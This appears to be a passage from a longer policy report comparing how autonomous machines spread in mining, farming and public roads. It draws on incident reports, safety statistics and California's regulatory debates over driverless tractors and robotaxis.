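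Carmakers, however, were slow to deliver self-driving cars. Boulanin records that Tesla expected large-scale sales in 2018, and Ford and Toyota in 2020. According to Guidehouse Insights, the Japanese manufacturer Komatsu began trials of driverless trucks in Australian iron mines in 2008, so mining companies can't have been waiting for the car industry to make sensors cheap. Boulanin also acknowledges that armies can rarely use civilian autonomy without substantial changes.

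### Four questions that divide the views

All three views can accommodate the bare fact that haul trucks came early and robotaxis late. They part on four more specific questions.

| Question | Proving-ground view | Closed-site view | Civilian-market view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did autonomy come first where people tolerated harm? | Yes, and early machines hurt people | No, it came first where few people were in the way | No, it came first where civilian demand had paid for the technology |
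| Does the technology pass between sectors? | Yes, from permissive sectors to strict ones | Only in part, because each site needs its own solution | Yes, from phones, cars and other mass products to everything else |
| Do risk norms pass between sectors? | Yes, and strict sectors become looser | No, each sector keeps limits that suit its own sites | Where they do, strict testing standards spread to looser sectors |
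| Where do AI agents first gain freedom? | Where people accept serious harm, as in war | Where operators can isolate the agent and undo its mistakes | Where there are the most customers, data and money |

On the question of harm, a mine that used driverless trucks early and had hardly any injuries would support the closed-site view, even if it had no rules about those trucks.

Proof that technology moved between sectors would not settle much unless it also showed the direction. In *Autonomy milestones in other sectors could build trust in AVs*, Halder proposed in 2019 that autonomy should start in places such as mines, move on to retirement communities and long-haul lorry routes, then to motorways, and reach cars for all roads last. Raswan, an engineer at the farm-machine company Agtonomy, urges mining companies to adapt proven methods from the wider self-driving field. Arthur D. Little also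 expected the car industry to help, through cheaper sensors. It considered a 10% annual fall in prices likely, which would halve the price of a sensor in about six and a half years. Technology could move in both directions, and Halder's route from mines to roads doesn't depend on anyone accepting injuries in the mines.

The question about norms can damage only the claim that habits spread, and leaves the claim about better machines standing.

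Evidence from AI agents may not distinguish the closed-site view from the civilian-market view. Software has a large paying market, and bad code is easy to undo, so early autonomy for coding agents would fit both views, though it would count against the proving-ground view. Large markets where mistakes are hard to undo, such as payments or medical treatment, would be more informative. If agents gained autonomy early there too, that would suggest that market demand matters more than a safe place to fail.

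### Comparing places inside one sector

Comparing sectors can't settle these questions by itself. A mine differs from a city street not only in its rules but also in its machines, speeds, wages, layout and the number of people nearby. With only four sectors and at least as many differences between them, any pattern has several possible explanations.

The cleanest test is to compare places with different rules in the same sector. A tractor is the same machine on either side of a state border, and the farms may grow similar crops and pay similar wages. If one state requires a driver and its neighbour does not, a difference in the use of driverless tractors is much more likely to come from the rule. Ding and Dafoe reason similarly in their history of electricity. They compare how Britain and Russia adopted electricity with how they adopted submarines in the same period, because a general weakness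 in Russia's forces should have affected both.

Neighbouring states are never identical, so it is better to compare how they change after one of them changes a rule. Suppose that driverless tractors rise from 2% to 10% of sales in a state that drops its rule requiring a driver, and from 3% to 6% in a neighbour that keeps one. If both states would otherwise have followed the same trend, the rule change accounts for five of the first state's eight percentage points of growth.

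That assumption can fail. A state may drop its rule because farmers there were already keen to buy the machines, or a robotaxi company may choose a city for both its permissive officials and its dry weather. Manufacturers also sell the same model in many places, so a strict rule in one large market could discourage them from developing it. Sales would then be low in places with and without the rule, and comparing them would make the rule seem to have little effect.

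Sales figures also need to be compared with injury figures, because a loose rule does not necessarily mean tolerance for harm. If driverless tractors spread faster where no rule requires a driver, and hurt almost nobody, then the rule was delaying a machine that was already safe enough for a field, as we would expect on the closed-site view. Faster sales would support the proving-ground view only if the machines had also hurt people and engineers had learned from those injuries.

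## Mining: driverless trucks on roads closed to the public

Mining companies have used driverless trucks since 2008, long enough to test whether the early trucks hurt people, as the proving-ground view implies, or hurt almost nobody, as the closed-site view implies.

### How autonomous haulage works

The biggest haul trucks carry more than 360 tonnes. Before a driverless one can start work, staff survey the mine's roads and enter them in a control system as a map of lanes, intersections, and places to load and dump. The truck finds its position on the map by satellite and keeps to its lane.

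A central system decides where each truck goes next and assigns it a path. Drivers of other vehicles have a screen in their cabs that shows each truck's permission line, the stretch it has clearance to use. People in a control room watch the fleet and step in when something goes wrong. One controller looks after about 25 trucks on average, according to an interview quoted in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024), a review written for the Australian coal industry.

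The map cannot show a fallen rock or a badly parked car, so the trucks also carry sensors such as lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Caterpillar's *Cat® Minestar™ Command for Hauling Manages the Autonomous Ecosystem* (2024) describes how the American manufacturer's trucks slow down or stop when they detect an obstacle or expect to meet another vehicle. A truck also stops if it loses its radio link with the control system. It may stop when a crewed vehicle nearby loses its own link, because the system can no longer locate that vehicle.

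These precautions depend on controlling every vehicle that enters. *Implications of an autonomous truck incident*, in Australia's Mining Monthly, reports that the iron-ore company Fortescue admits only specially fitted vehicles and trained staff to its autonomous zones. People still work inside the zones. When the article appeared, no manufacturer had automated loading, so each excavator still had an operator. Crews also drive graders to maintain the roads and water carts to keep the dust down, and these crews are the people a driverless truck is most likely to hurt.

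### Adoption since 2008

Komatsu brought the first commercial driverless truck system to market in 2008, according to Mining Connection's *Komatsu Commissions Its 1,000th Ultra-class Autonomous Haul Truck* (2026). Caterpillar began testing autonomous trucks at a customer's mine in 2011 and put its first eight to work in Western Australia in 2013, according to its *Building on a 40-Year Legacy of Development Expertise*. Growth was slow at first. Caterpillar's autonomous fleet still had only about 150 trucks when it had hauled a billion tonnes of material, according to Mining Magazine's *Cat hits heavy hauling milestone*.

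The table shows how quickly this changed. The 2022 figures come from Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, and the later ones from the data company GlobalData, as reported by Mining Technology.

| Date | World | Australia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,070 | 706 | – |
| July 2024 | 2,080 | 927 | 562 |
| July 2025 | 3,832 | 1,024 | 2,090 |

Canada had 344 driverless trucks in July 2025 and Chile had 208. China accounted for 87% of the world's growth over those twelve months, and Australia's share of the fleet fell from two thirds in 2022 to just over a quarter. A forecast cited by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues put the world total at just over 1,800 by the end of 2025, but the total was already more than twice that in July.

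Komatsu put its 1,000th very large autonomous truck into service at a gold mine in Nevada in April 2026. Chinese companies report higher totals. By August 2026 Eacon, which supplies autonomous-driving systems, had automated more than 3,000 trucks (China Money Network, *Eacon Mining Technology Revolutionizes Mining Truck Design in China*, 2026), and its rival CiDi had shipped more than 1,900 (Gonzalez, *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales*, 2026). By October more than 1,500 of Eacon's installations were on battery-electric trucks (Edstrom, *Battery Electric Use Of China Autonomous Truck Solution Soar*, 2026). Eacon and two partners have also built a truck with no cab that can drive equally well in either direction, so it does not need to turn round.

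Adding these totals together may overcount the trucks in service. The Eacon and CiDi figures alone come to about 4,900, close to what GlobalData expected worldwide at the end of 2030. Real growth explains part of the difference from GlobalData's figures, but a cumulative total can include trucks that no longer run. Eacon also fits its system to trucks that other companies build, so the same truck may appear in two companies' totals.

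Counts for a single company also vary. GlobalData counted 305 trucks at Rio Tinto in July 2025, while Canadian Mining Journal's *Fortescue extends autonomous mining truck agreement with Caterpillar* reports more than 400. One Caterpillar web page lists more than 820 trucks, and another, *Cat® Autonomy Solutions*, lists "nearly 700". The lower figure is probably older, since InvestMETS's *Caterpillar powers on* (2026) reports 690 trucks at the end of 2024 and 827 a year later.

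### What a record without injuries can show

Caterpillar (2022) reported that its autonomous trucks had driven 147 million km since 2013 with no lost-time injury, meaning one that keeps a worker off the job. By the 3/*n* rule for a record with no events, the true rate is probably below 2 lost-time injuries per 100 million km, or 3.3 per 100 million miles. American roads had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013. By these figures, the trucks appear more than twenty times safer than ordinary traffic.

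The comparison is misleading because a haul truck can drive for miles without passing anyone. Suppose, for illustration, that an autonomous truck meets a person or a crewed vehicle once every 100 km. Caterpillar's 147 million km would then contain 1.47 million encounters, and the rule would imply only that fewer than one encounter in 490,000 ends in an injury. Now suppose a robotaxi passes ten other road users in every kilometre. If it injured someone once in 490,000 encounters, it would do so about every 49,000 km, which is some forty times the American rate of reported injuries. The mining record therefore cannot rule out an injury rate per encounter that would be far too high for a city.

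The distance, 91 million miles, is also too short to conclude much about deaths. It is a third of what a fleet would have to drive without a death to match the American road rate. Caterpillar's trucks had moved about 4 billion tonnes by then and have now moved more than 11 billion. If distance grew in proportion, they have driven about 400 million km. The bound on lost-time injuries would fall to about 0.75 per 100 million km, but the problem of exposure would remain.

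Caterpillar's 2024 statement covers injuries "resulting from the mining trucks operating autonomously", which might exclude accidents that happen while someone is driving one of the trucks by hand, for instance to recover it after a breakdown. In October 2018 a worker in Western Australia restarted a stopped autonomous truck and drove it up a ramp into the path of another that was passing. The first truck had not yet begun to broadcast its position, and nothing in the cab warned the driver. Nobody was hurt, but it isn't obvious whether an injury there would have counted as resulting from autonomous operation.

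### Two incidents in Western Australia

The state's safety regulator publishes reports on serious accidents and near misses, which give a fuller picture than the makers' accounts. On a night shift in August 2014, a controller directed an autonomous truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to an excavator. The intersection was on the control system's map, but nobody had marked it on the ground or told other drivers about it. A water cart was coming the other way. The truck detected it but was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time. The collision badly damaged the truck and caused minor injuries to the water cart's driver, according to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*.

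The water cart had a screen that showed the truck's path, but its driver was not fully aware of where the truck was going. WorkSafe WA also blamed poor procedures for changing the roads in the control system. Somebody in an office had made a mistake earlier, and the sensors and brakes had only a few seconds to compensate for it.

In December 2019 a trailer that provided wireless coverage failed at another open pit, and two autonomous trucks stopped. The trucks were still connected, but crewed vehicles nearby had lost contact, and the system was holding the trucks outside a "safety bubble" around those vehicles. Staff assumed that the trucks had lost their link and sent two operators to drive them away. Staff had also begun deactivating the crewed vehicles, and deactivating the last one removed the bubble. The trucks sounded their horns twice and drove off just as the operators were about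 to board. One operator got into the cab and took control, while the other stepped clear as the second truck went past.

WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* records that the trucks did not detect a person about to climb aboard. The operators had not looked at the lights that show a truck's mode, and earlier communication problems may have made them less wary. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues point out that everything in the system had worked as designed.

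The danger in that case came when the trucks started again. Stopping is a good response to a lost signal only if everyone nearby knows when the machine may move again. Restarts have led to collisions at other mines. At Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine in 2019, a truck stopped when its wireless link failed, then reversed into a parked truck once the link returned. At the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland, an excavator operator left the cab during a communications failure. The link came back as the operator was returning, and an autonomous truck reversed into the excavator.

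### How often things go wrong

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues examined 53 summaries of incidents with autonomous haul trucks that the Western Australian regulator published between January 2010 and May 2021. In the most common type, with 18 cases, a crewed vehicle strayed into a truck's permission line. Seven of these cases ended in a collision. In ten cases a truck lost its grip on a wet road, and one of those trucks rolled onto its side. In two cases an autonomous truck hit another after rain, with nobody in either cab.

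One driver of a light vehicle went straight through an intersection less than 10 metres in front of a turning truck. The truck braked and stopped. The researchers suspect that the driver trusted it to stop, and say that the same behaviour on a slippery road could plausibly kill someone. The driver did not report the incident, which was discovered only through replays of the system's data.

Incident counts can mislead when comparing driverless and crewed trucks, because autonomous trucks record events that people might not report. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, studied 998 incidents at one Western Australian mine. Crewed trucks averaged 968 incidents per million hours of driving and driverless ones 866, only about 10% fewer. The main hazard with crewed trucks was the driver's lack of awareness, and with driverless ones it was the state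 of the road, including objects on it. Pascoe and colleagues conclude that automation changed the mine's risks but did not eliminate them.

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite the same study for a much more favorable result, a fall of more than 90% in the overall rate of truck incidents at BHP's Jimblebar mine over the four years in which autonomous trucks arrived. Both figures can be right if incidents with both kinds of truck became rarer. In that case, better roads, procedures and training probably account for much of the fall, along with the removal of drivers. All these rates count incidents rather than injuries, so they include a driverless truck sliding into a bank of earth with nobody inside to hurt.

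Todd Pascoe's doctoral thesis, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), compares the causes of incidents involving driverless trucks with the experiences of the people who work around them. One controller, who called the job "relentless", told Pascoe that 40 drivers used to think for themselves, but now one controller has to plan the work of 25 trucks. Another researcher saw controllers work for up to six hours without a break. Automation moved some of the mine's risk into the control room, where a tired person can make a mistake that affects many trucks.

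### Deaths

As of late 2026, there appears to be no public report of a driverless haul truck killing anyone. The evidence is strongest for Australia, where regulators publish reports even of near misses, and weaker for China, where fleet counts are much easier to find than injury figures.

Haul trucks with drivers still kill people. In August 2018 a driver in Western Australia lost control of a loaded truck on a long ramp and died when it crashed into a windrow, the bank of earth at the side of the road, according to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 267*. In July 2026 an American miner died when two haul trucks collided, according to the *Fatality Alert* (2026) from MSHA, the federal mine-safety agency. Autonomous trucks might have had the same crashes, but nobody would have been in the cabs.

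Later that month a haul truck and a light vehicle collided at the Peak Downs coal mine in Queensland. The light vehicle's passenger died and the truck's driver was unhurt, according to Resources Safety & Health Queensland's *Fatal accident involving light vehicle at coal mine* (2026). Taking the driver out of the truck would not have protected the passenger. The most common incidents with autonomous trucks also involve crewed vehicles on the same roads, so a first death involving an autonomous truck would probably happen in a similar way.

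### Western Australia's code of practice

Western Australia had no code specifically for autonomous machines until 2015, seven years after the first commercial system. That year the Department of Mines and Petroleum published *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, developed by a group of mine operators, equipment makers and regulators. The code sets out good practice under the state's existing mine-safety law but is not a law, and an operator may use another method that is at least as safe. A court may still use the code to judge what was reasonably practicable, and an inspector may refer to it when ordering a mine to improve or stop work.

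The code contains no numerical limit on injuries. Its central test is that the controls on an autonomous operation should make it at least as safe as a crewed one could reasonably be expected to be, even if the machines lose contact with the control system. To get there, an operator should:

- assess the risks of the site and submit a project management plan to the department;
- keep autonomous machines apart from people and crewed vehicles where possible, control who enters, and consider separate roads for light vehicles;
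- make sure that the machines shut down safely when part of the system fails, and that staff can shut them down in an emergency;
- approve, test and record every change to the system or the mine's layout;
- consult workers about the hazards and train everyone on site;
- report and investigate incidents together with the system's builder and the department.

Several of these measures apply directly to the two incidents. Proper control of changes might have prevented the water-cart collision, which happened a year before the code appeared. But four years after the code appeared, two trucks moved as workers tried to board them. Written procedures could not help operators who misunderstood why the trucks had stopped.

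Removing the driver from a haul truck makes it easier for a mining company to meet a requirement that the mine be as safe as it was with drivers. The driver is one of the people most likely to die in an accident involving the truck, so a large part of the risk disappears at once, even if the software is mediocre. A robotaxi still carries passengers and meets pedestrians, so its operator has to get the same improvement from better driving.

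Regulators have deliberately kept the rules flexible. Peter O'Loughlin, a senior mines inspector in Western Australia, told a conference that non-prescriptive regulation would let autonomous systems keep developing. Queensland's regulator expects operators to design their own safety procedures and then audits them. After the Goonyella collision, the Mining and Energy Union called for the state's coal-mine safety law to cover the new risks explicitly. Its safety representative, Jason Hill, wanted no vehicle to operate while a mine worker was on the ground in the area.

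### China's faster growth

China's autonomous fleet nearly quadrupled in a year while Australia's grew by about 10%, but this difference is by itself poor evidence that Chinese regulators tolerate more risk. Australia started early, and its big iron-ore companies had already converted much of their fleets. About 80% of Rio Tinto's haul trucks in the Pilbara region were autonomous when Australia's Mining Monthly reported on the Goonyella collision. China had many more trucks left to convert, and a single coal mine, Baishihu, accounted for 420 of its autonomous trucks by July 2025. Published accounts of the boom concentrate on the number of trucks, so it is difficult to compare the two countries' rules.

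Closed sites seem to matter in China too, judging by where it allows full autonomy. In Xinhua's *From test grounds to worksites, China scales up real-world deployment* (2026), an engineer at a truck manufacturer says that heavy trucks drive themselves in ports, mines and logistics parks, while on long motorway journeys the software only assists a driver. The state news agency calls China "the perfect proving ground" for these trucks, but attributes this to the country's enormous freight market.

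### Tolerance or a closed site?

The record mostly supports the closed-site view. Mines got ahead without a string of deaths or serious injuries that companies and regulators chose to overlook. The trucks made many mistakes, but most hurt nobody because the cabs were empty and other people were usually elsewhere. *When Robots Collide* (2025), published by the industry website OpenAutonomy, reports that two autonomous trucks slid into each other in the rain at Jimblebar in March 2019, and that engineers then changed the control settings and the rules for shutting down in wet weather. The website presents such collisions as useful lessons, and they do show that a mine can be a proving ground, but this one damaged two trucks and injured no workers.

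Tolerance for harm played a smaller part. Western Australia let companies run the trucks for years before it had a code for them, and mines kept using them after the water-cart driver's injury and several narrow escapes. Regulators and companies therefore accepted some uncertainty about the danger to the crews who remained. A ban after the first collision would have slowed the technology. Regulators could be patient because mines could reduce the risk by keeping people off the roads, and because driverless trucks spared drivers a dangerous job.

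Companies wanted driverless trucks for financial reasons. A big fleet also spreads the cost of surveying the roads and building a control room over more trucks. Caterpillar's first autonomous quarry project has four trucks that work ten hours a day, and the company has had to adapt its system to make such a small operation profitable. Caterpillar automated large mines years earlier, even though quarries also keep the public out.

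## Farming: self-steering machines and California's driver rule

A mine can keep almost everyone off its haul roads, but on many farms people have to work beside the machines, picking fruit or weeding while a tractor passes along the next row. Farmers can keep people out of a field for some jobs, such as tilling and spraying, and driverless machines have advanced most in those jobs.

### From satellite steering to an empty cab

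Tractors gained autonomy one function at a time, starting with steering. An ordinary satellite receiver can be off by metres, so the tractor also uses a correction signal, often from a fixed station nearby, that cuts the error to a few centimetres. Software compares the tractor's position with a line on a stored map and steers the tractor back to the line when it drifts. The driver stays aboard to keep a lookout and monitor whatever the tractor is pulling.

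Without a driver, a machine needs another way to detect people in its path. GUSS, a company in Fresno County, California, makes a driverless sprayer for orchards and vineyards that moves at about 2 mph. *CA to revisit ban on driverless tractors* (Hampton, 2025) describes its safety systems. Lidar detects people and obstacles, and a bumper shuts off the engine and locks the brakes. One person supervises up to eight sprayers on a laptop from a pickup truck at the side of the field, and wears a vest that makes a sprayer pause if it comes within 30 feet.

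Saga Robotics' Thorvald robot weighs about 900 pounds, roughly a tenth as much as a tractor and spray rig. It drives through vineyards at night with ultraviolet lamps that damage the DNA of mildew. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that six were working on 200 acres of organic vines near Hopland, in northern California, and that a person in the field controlled them.

Full-size tractors have also begun to work without a driver. John Deere showed one in January 2022 and said farmers could buy it later that year, according to Precision Farming Dealer (2022). By early 2025 the company had introduced a large driverless tractor in the Midwest to break up the soil before planting (tillage). It has since begun trials of another for tree crops. Agtonomy, a company in the San Francisco Bay Area, supplies driverless software to tractor manufacturers.

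### How many are at work

Nobody appears to publish a count of driverless tractors comparable to GlobalData's count of mine trucks. Angela Godwin, Mendocino County's agricultural commissioner, keeps no inventory and could not confidently identify any robots in the county besides the six near Hopland.

Figures from individual companies suggest that farms make little use of autonomous machines. Castoro Cellars, a winery on California's Central Coast, used Thorvald robots for three seasons and in May 2026 expanded their use to more than 600 acres. Raven, which makes autonomous spreaders and similar machines, had run 18 of them for a total of just over 8,000 hours by 2022, or about 440 hours each, which is less than a busy mine truck works in a month. More than 400 companies now make crop robots, but many of the American ones have stalled before reaching any scale, according to Monterey County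 NOW's *Crop robotics is growing fast*. Monarch Tractor, the company at the centre of California's dispute, laid off 97 workers in November 2025.

### Dangerous work and light enforcement

Despite farming's high death rate, the federal government barely polices safety on small farms. Since the 1970s, Congress's budgets for OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, have barred it from spending money to enforce its rules on farms with ten or fewer employees and no temporary labour camp. The farmer's immediate family do not count as employees. Federal farm rules do not specifically address driverless machines on farms of any size.

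California has its own workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, which enforces rules written by a separate Standards Board of seven members appointed by the governor. Since 1977 the state has required self-propelled farm equipment, when moving under its own power, to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". The operator may stand elsewhere on the vehicle only if the controls are within 10 feet and easy to reach, and the machine goes no faster than 2 mph. According to Agri-Pulse, a farm-news service, the state wanted to prevent rollovers and stop drivers from jumping off moving machines, both of which had killed or injured field workers.

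Tolerance for harm in American farming is therefore high in practice, though mostly for harm to farmers and their families. California is the exception, with one very strict rule that protects employees.

### The petitions of 2019 and 2022

The Association of Equipment Manufacturers (AEM) petitioned the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board in November 2018 to let an operator control highly automated machines from elsewhere, as long as farmers followed the manufacturer's instructions. AEM wrote that many of the machines needed to work close to people. Cal/OSHA visited two sites that used relevant technology and advised against the change because there was very little data to establish a safety record. A draft board decision would have set up an advisory committee. Instead, the board denied the petition in May 2019, according to The Mendocino Voice.

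Monarch, which makes "driver optional" tractors, made a more careful request in December 2021. It proposed that manufacturers test each technology in two stages. The tractor would first work for up to 500 hours or one year with an operator aboard, then for another 500 hours, across all four seasons, with a remote operator on site. One close call during testing would keep it from advancing to the next stage. In ordinary use, the tractor would have to stop completely before anyone got within 7 feet.

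The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board again received conflicting advice. Cal/OSHA recommended denial, saying there were too few data to conclude that an autonomous tractor was as safe as one with a human operator. The board's staff recommended a committee to discuss issues such as emergency stops and how a machine should restart. The staff also noted that ISO 18497, an international design standard for these machines, gives general principles but no specific benchmarks.

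The board voted four to three on June 16, 2022, to deny the petition. Laura Stock, who directed a workplace-health programme at the University of California, Berkeley, and David Harrison, an officer of a union that opposed the petition, argued that Monarch's data could not show whether workers were safe. Nola Kennedy, a professor of occupational health who wanted to move forward, replied that the board could also use data from other states and other manufacturers. The majority preferred to wait for the result of a trial Monarch was running in California.

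### What Monarch's trial could show

Monarch had a temporary experimental variance, which let it break the driver rule under set conditions while Cal/OSHA gathered evidence. By the time of the vote, the company had reported more than 1,300 hours over two years without an accident, injury or close call. Under the rule for clean records used earlier for surgeons and cars, the true rate of such events is below about one in 430 hours, so a tractor that works 500 hours a year could still have one every year.

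Evidence about deaths would take far longer to collect. Farming's death rate of 20.9 per 100,000 full-time workers is roughly one death in 9.6 million working hours. To show with 95% confidence that driverless tractors kill no more often than that, a fleet would have to run for nearly 29 million hours without a death. A thousand tractors, each working 500 hours a year, would take about 57 years to reach that total.

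The trial was due to last five years, until 2026. Its small size was a problem, but the lack of data on safety around workers was a worse one. There were no workers in the fields where the tractors ran, so after 1,300 hours Monarch had no new evidence on the question that divided the board.

Growers describe this as a trap. Michael Miiller of the California Association of Winegrape Growers, who sat on the state's later advisory committee, told The Mendocino Voice that unions wanted data from California workplaces that nobody could legally collect. That isn't quite right, because a variance can permit what the rule forbids. A trial with trained volunteers, a safety observer and union representatives might have supplied some of the missing evidence. But variances take a long time to get, and by late 2025 only Monarch had gone through the process, although Agtonomy had applied that January.

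John Shutske, a farm-safety specialist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, told the committee's first meeting that manufacturers should use the hours to record what the machine's sensors detected and how it responded, Agri-Pulse reported. Regulators would learn much more from a thousand hours in which a tractor correctly stopped for 200 people than from a thousand hours in an empty field. With no failures in 200 encounters, the tractor's chance of failing to stop would probably be below 1.5%. That would still be far too high for a vineyard full of pickers, but engineers could add staged tests with dummies at little risk to anyone.

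### Empty fields and small robots

In August 2024 Cal/OSHA issued a memo confirming that a field with no employees in it is not a workplace under its authority, so a driverless tractor may work there. ISHN, a safety magazine, had attributed this view to the agency in an article on the first petition, so Cal/OSHA had apparently held it for years. The memo still gave farmers some certainty and clearly allowed GUSS sprayers, which already worked in orchards with no people in them because of the chemicals.

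The meaning of "empty" is less clear. Godwin thinks night work like Thorvald's qualifies, but somebody is in the field controlling those robots, and Cal/OSHA has not confirmed Godwin's reading.

Cal/OSHA's bigger change in 2024 was a proposal to let some driverless machines work near people, after it had opposed both petitions. The machines could not exceed 500 pounds, 20 horsepower or 2 mph. These limits reduce the severity of a collision. A 9,000-pound tractor and sprayer moving at 8 mph has nearly 300 times the kinetic energy of a 500-pound robot at 2 mph. The limits also rule out most useful machines, including the 900-pound Thorvald. Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Flash Report* objected that farms in other states already used autonomous equipment far beyond the limits, and gave speeds of 8 to 12 mph for commercial models.

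### Four options and no decision

The board set up an advisory committee in November 2024, five years after its staff first suggested one. The committee's 26 members came from farming, manufacturing, unions, universities and state agencies, and it met three times in 2025. It found almost no injury data on autonomous tractors in California or abroad, largely because accident reports do not distinguish them from ordinary tractors. Staff then gave the board four options.

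| Option | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Allow only light, low-powered, slow machines near people | Most tractors would remain barred |
| Require a safety driver or nearby observer during testing | Makers say that a staged process borrowed from driverless cars could take almost a decade |
| Have Cal/OSHA approve each machine before sale, with prompt reports of accidents and near misses | The agency already has a backlog, and hundreds of applications might arrive |
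| Make no new rule and rely on variances | Companies must still apply case by case to work near people |

The second option drew on the state's licensing of driverless cars. Several companies and investors considered the fourth option the least bad, provided the state made better use of its existing powers. Connie Bowen, a farm-technology investor, warned that start-ups raise money on 18-month timelines and would fail if they had to wait a year or more for a permit.

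On November 20, 2025, the board declined to vote on the committee's recommendation and told it to find a faster approach better suited to farms, according to AEM's *California Advocacy* (2025). But the board's chair, Joe Alioto, called the report purely informational and promised that no decision would come soon.

Farm groups then turned to the legislature and agreed with its leaders on a text that would have allowed autonomous machines on farms across the state. Users would have had to report injuries, incidents and any workers who lost their jobs to the machines. But the employment bill that both houses passed on August 31, 2026 omitted that text, which California Farm Bureau's *Labor Budget Trailer Bill Reprieves Sheep and Goats* (2026) attributes to opposition from labour. The Farm Bureau has made changing the rule one of its highest priorities for next year.

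The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* lists an online stakeholder meeting on autonomous tractors for December 1, 2026. As of December 5, there appears to be no public account of its outcome. The notice does not yet name a section of the safety code to revise, and the 1977 rule remains in force.

### The driver's risk and the picker's risk

Growers argue that removing the driver saves lives. Rollovers are the leading cause of fatal farm accidents, according to Western Livestock Journal's *Farm groups seek new autonomous tractor regulation*. Tim Bucher, who runs Agtonomy, has rolled tractors, once suffering a severe concussion. Driverless sprayers also keep people away from pesticides. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau says regulators should compare the machines with farm work as it is now, not with an unachievable ideal.

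Unions and worker advocates are more concerned about people on the ground. A driverless sprayer in an empty orchard removes the danger to a driver without endangering anyone else, but a driverless tractor among 30 pickers may endanger all of them. If the added risk is the same for each picker, the tractor reduces total risk only if that added risk is less than a thirtieth of the risk it removes from the driver. Little's comparison is the right one, but it has to include the pickers, and there is almost no data about them.

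Less than two weeks after the 2022 vote, AEM tried to fill the gap with the record of driverless mine trucks, writing to Cal/OSHA that the trucks had covered 90 million miles with no lost-time injuries related to the system. That evidence does not transfer well to farms, because mines restrict who enters their autonomous zones, while fruit pickers work on foot, may be new to the farm and may be hidden by leaves.

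Little's argument about consistency is stronger. Similar machines already work without a rider in California's parks and along its roadsides, so farm workers get a protection that groundskeepers do not. Worker advocates could answer that the state should protect groundskeepers too. But differences in risk don't easily explain this gap, which suggests that the state has kept the rule partly because it already existed and unions defended it.

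Unions and farm workers also fear that the machines will replace people, a concern outside Cal/OSHA's authority. Bucher replies that labour is short and that Agtonomy's customers in other states have not needed fewer workers. If the companies are right about labour, driverless tractors offer farmers less than driverless trucks offer a mine. Industry leaders told Western Livestock Journal that the return often comes from using fuel and pesticide more precisely rather than from saving wages.

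The two sides are closer on data than on anything else. Rob Carrion, who represents Operating Engineers Local 3 and served on the committee, wants more information on incidents and near misses, and the failed bill would have required incident reports. But those reports would have come only after the machines were working around people, and the unions wanted evidence first. Miiller has proposed an interim period in which farms could use the machines while California built its own data set. Regulators in Western Australia accepted something similar for mines, where it was much easier to keep people out of the way.

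### States without the rule

Farm groups say California is the only state with such a ban. "In every other state, we operate freely", Bucher told Western Livestock Journal. If rules like California's hold autonomy back, driverless machines should have spread faster elsewhere.

Some evidence suggests that California's rule has led companies to take driverless machines to other states. John Deere brought its tillage tractor to the Midwest first and has said it would like to work with California to bring it there. Agtonomy often operates out of state. But the Midwest was a likely place for Deere to start regardless of California's rule, because its big, open grain fields are easy to map and usually empty during tillage. California, by contrast, grows a lot of fruit, nuts and vegetables, which need narrow rows and many workers.

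California's driver rule has not kept companies from developing autonomous farm machines in the state. GUSS developed its sprayer there, although California is the strictest state, but workers stay out of the orchard during spraying anyway. Monarch and Agtonomy are also Californian. The rule has had the most effect on machines that work among people, such as the driverless carts that carry trays of grapes from pickers to a collection point. Farms elsewhere use these carts in ways that California farms cannot.

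Nobody has published sales by state, so it is not possible to measure how much faster driverless machines spread in states without a driver rule. Evidence about harm is just as limited. Accident reports in the looser states seldom record whether a tractor was driving itself, so they cannot show whether the proving-ground view or the closed-site view is right. Carnegie Mellon University did collect safety data from automated tractors in a Florida orange grove, and Shutske cited the study to the committee as proof that California need not start from scratch. But those data exist because researchers set out to record close calls, and permitting the machines does not by itself produce such records.

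## Public roads: driverless cars and the demand to beat human drivers

Robotaxis share the road with children, cyclists, drunk drivers and police officers, none of whom agreed to take part in a trial. A farmer can clear an orchard before spraying, but a robotaxi operator can't clear city streets, so it has to make failures rare or mild. Regulators and critics mostly judge robotaxis against human drivers, though they disagree about which human drivers to use for the comparison.

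### How companies and regulators contain the risk

Companies begin by limiting where their cars may go. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, says that Waymo has driven mostly on city streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where a crash does less damage. In California the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must approve the area where they drive. Until November 2025 it kept Waymo mainly to the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and the city of Los Angeles, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

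The car also starts out with a safety driver, a person at the wheel who can take over. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the state's latest rules, which require 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before a company can apply to run a commercial service. If a car covered 50,000 miles without an injury crash, the 3/*n* rule would show only that its rate was probably below 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate in Waymo's cities. The permit therefore depends heavily on a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the car and its operation are safe. According to a 2026 California Assembly paper, 36 companies have permits to test with a driver, six have permits to test without one, and Waymo is the only autonomous-vehicle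 company with a deployment permit.

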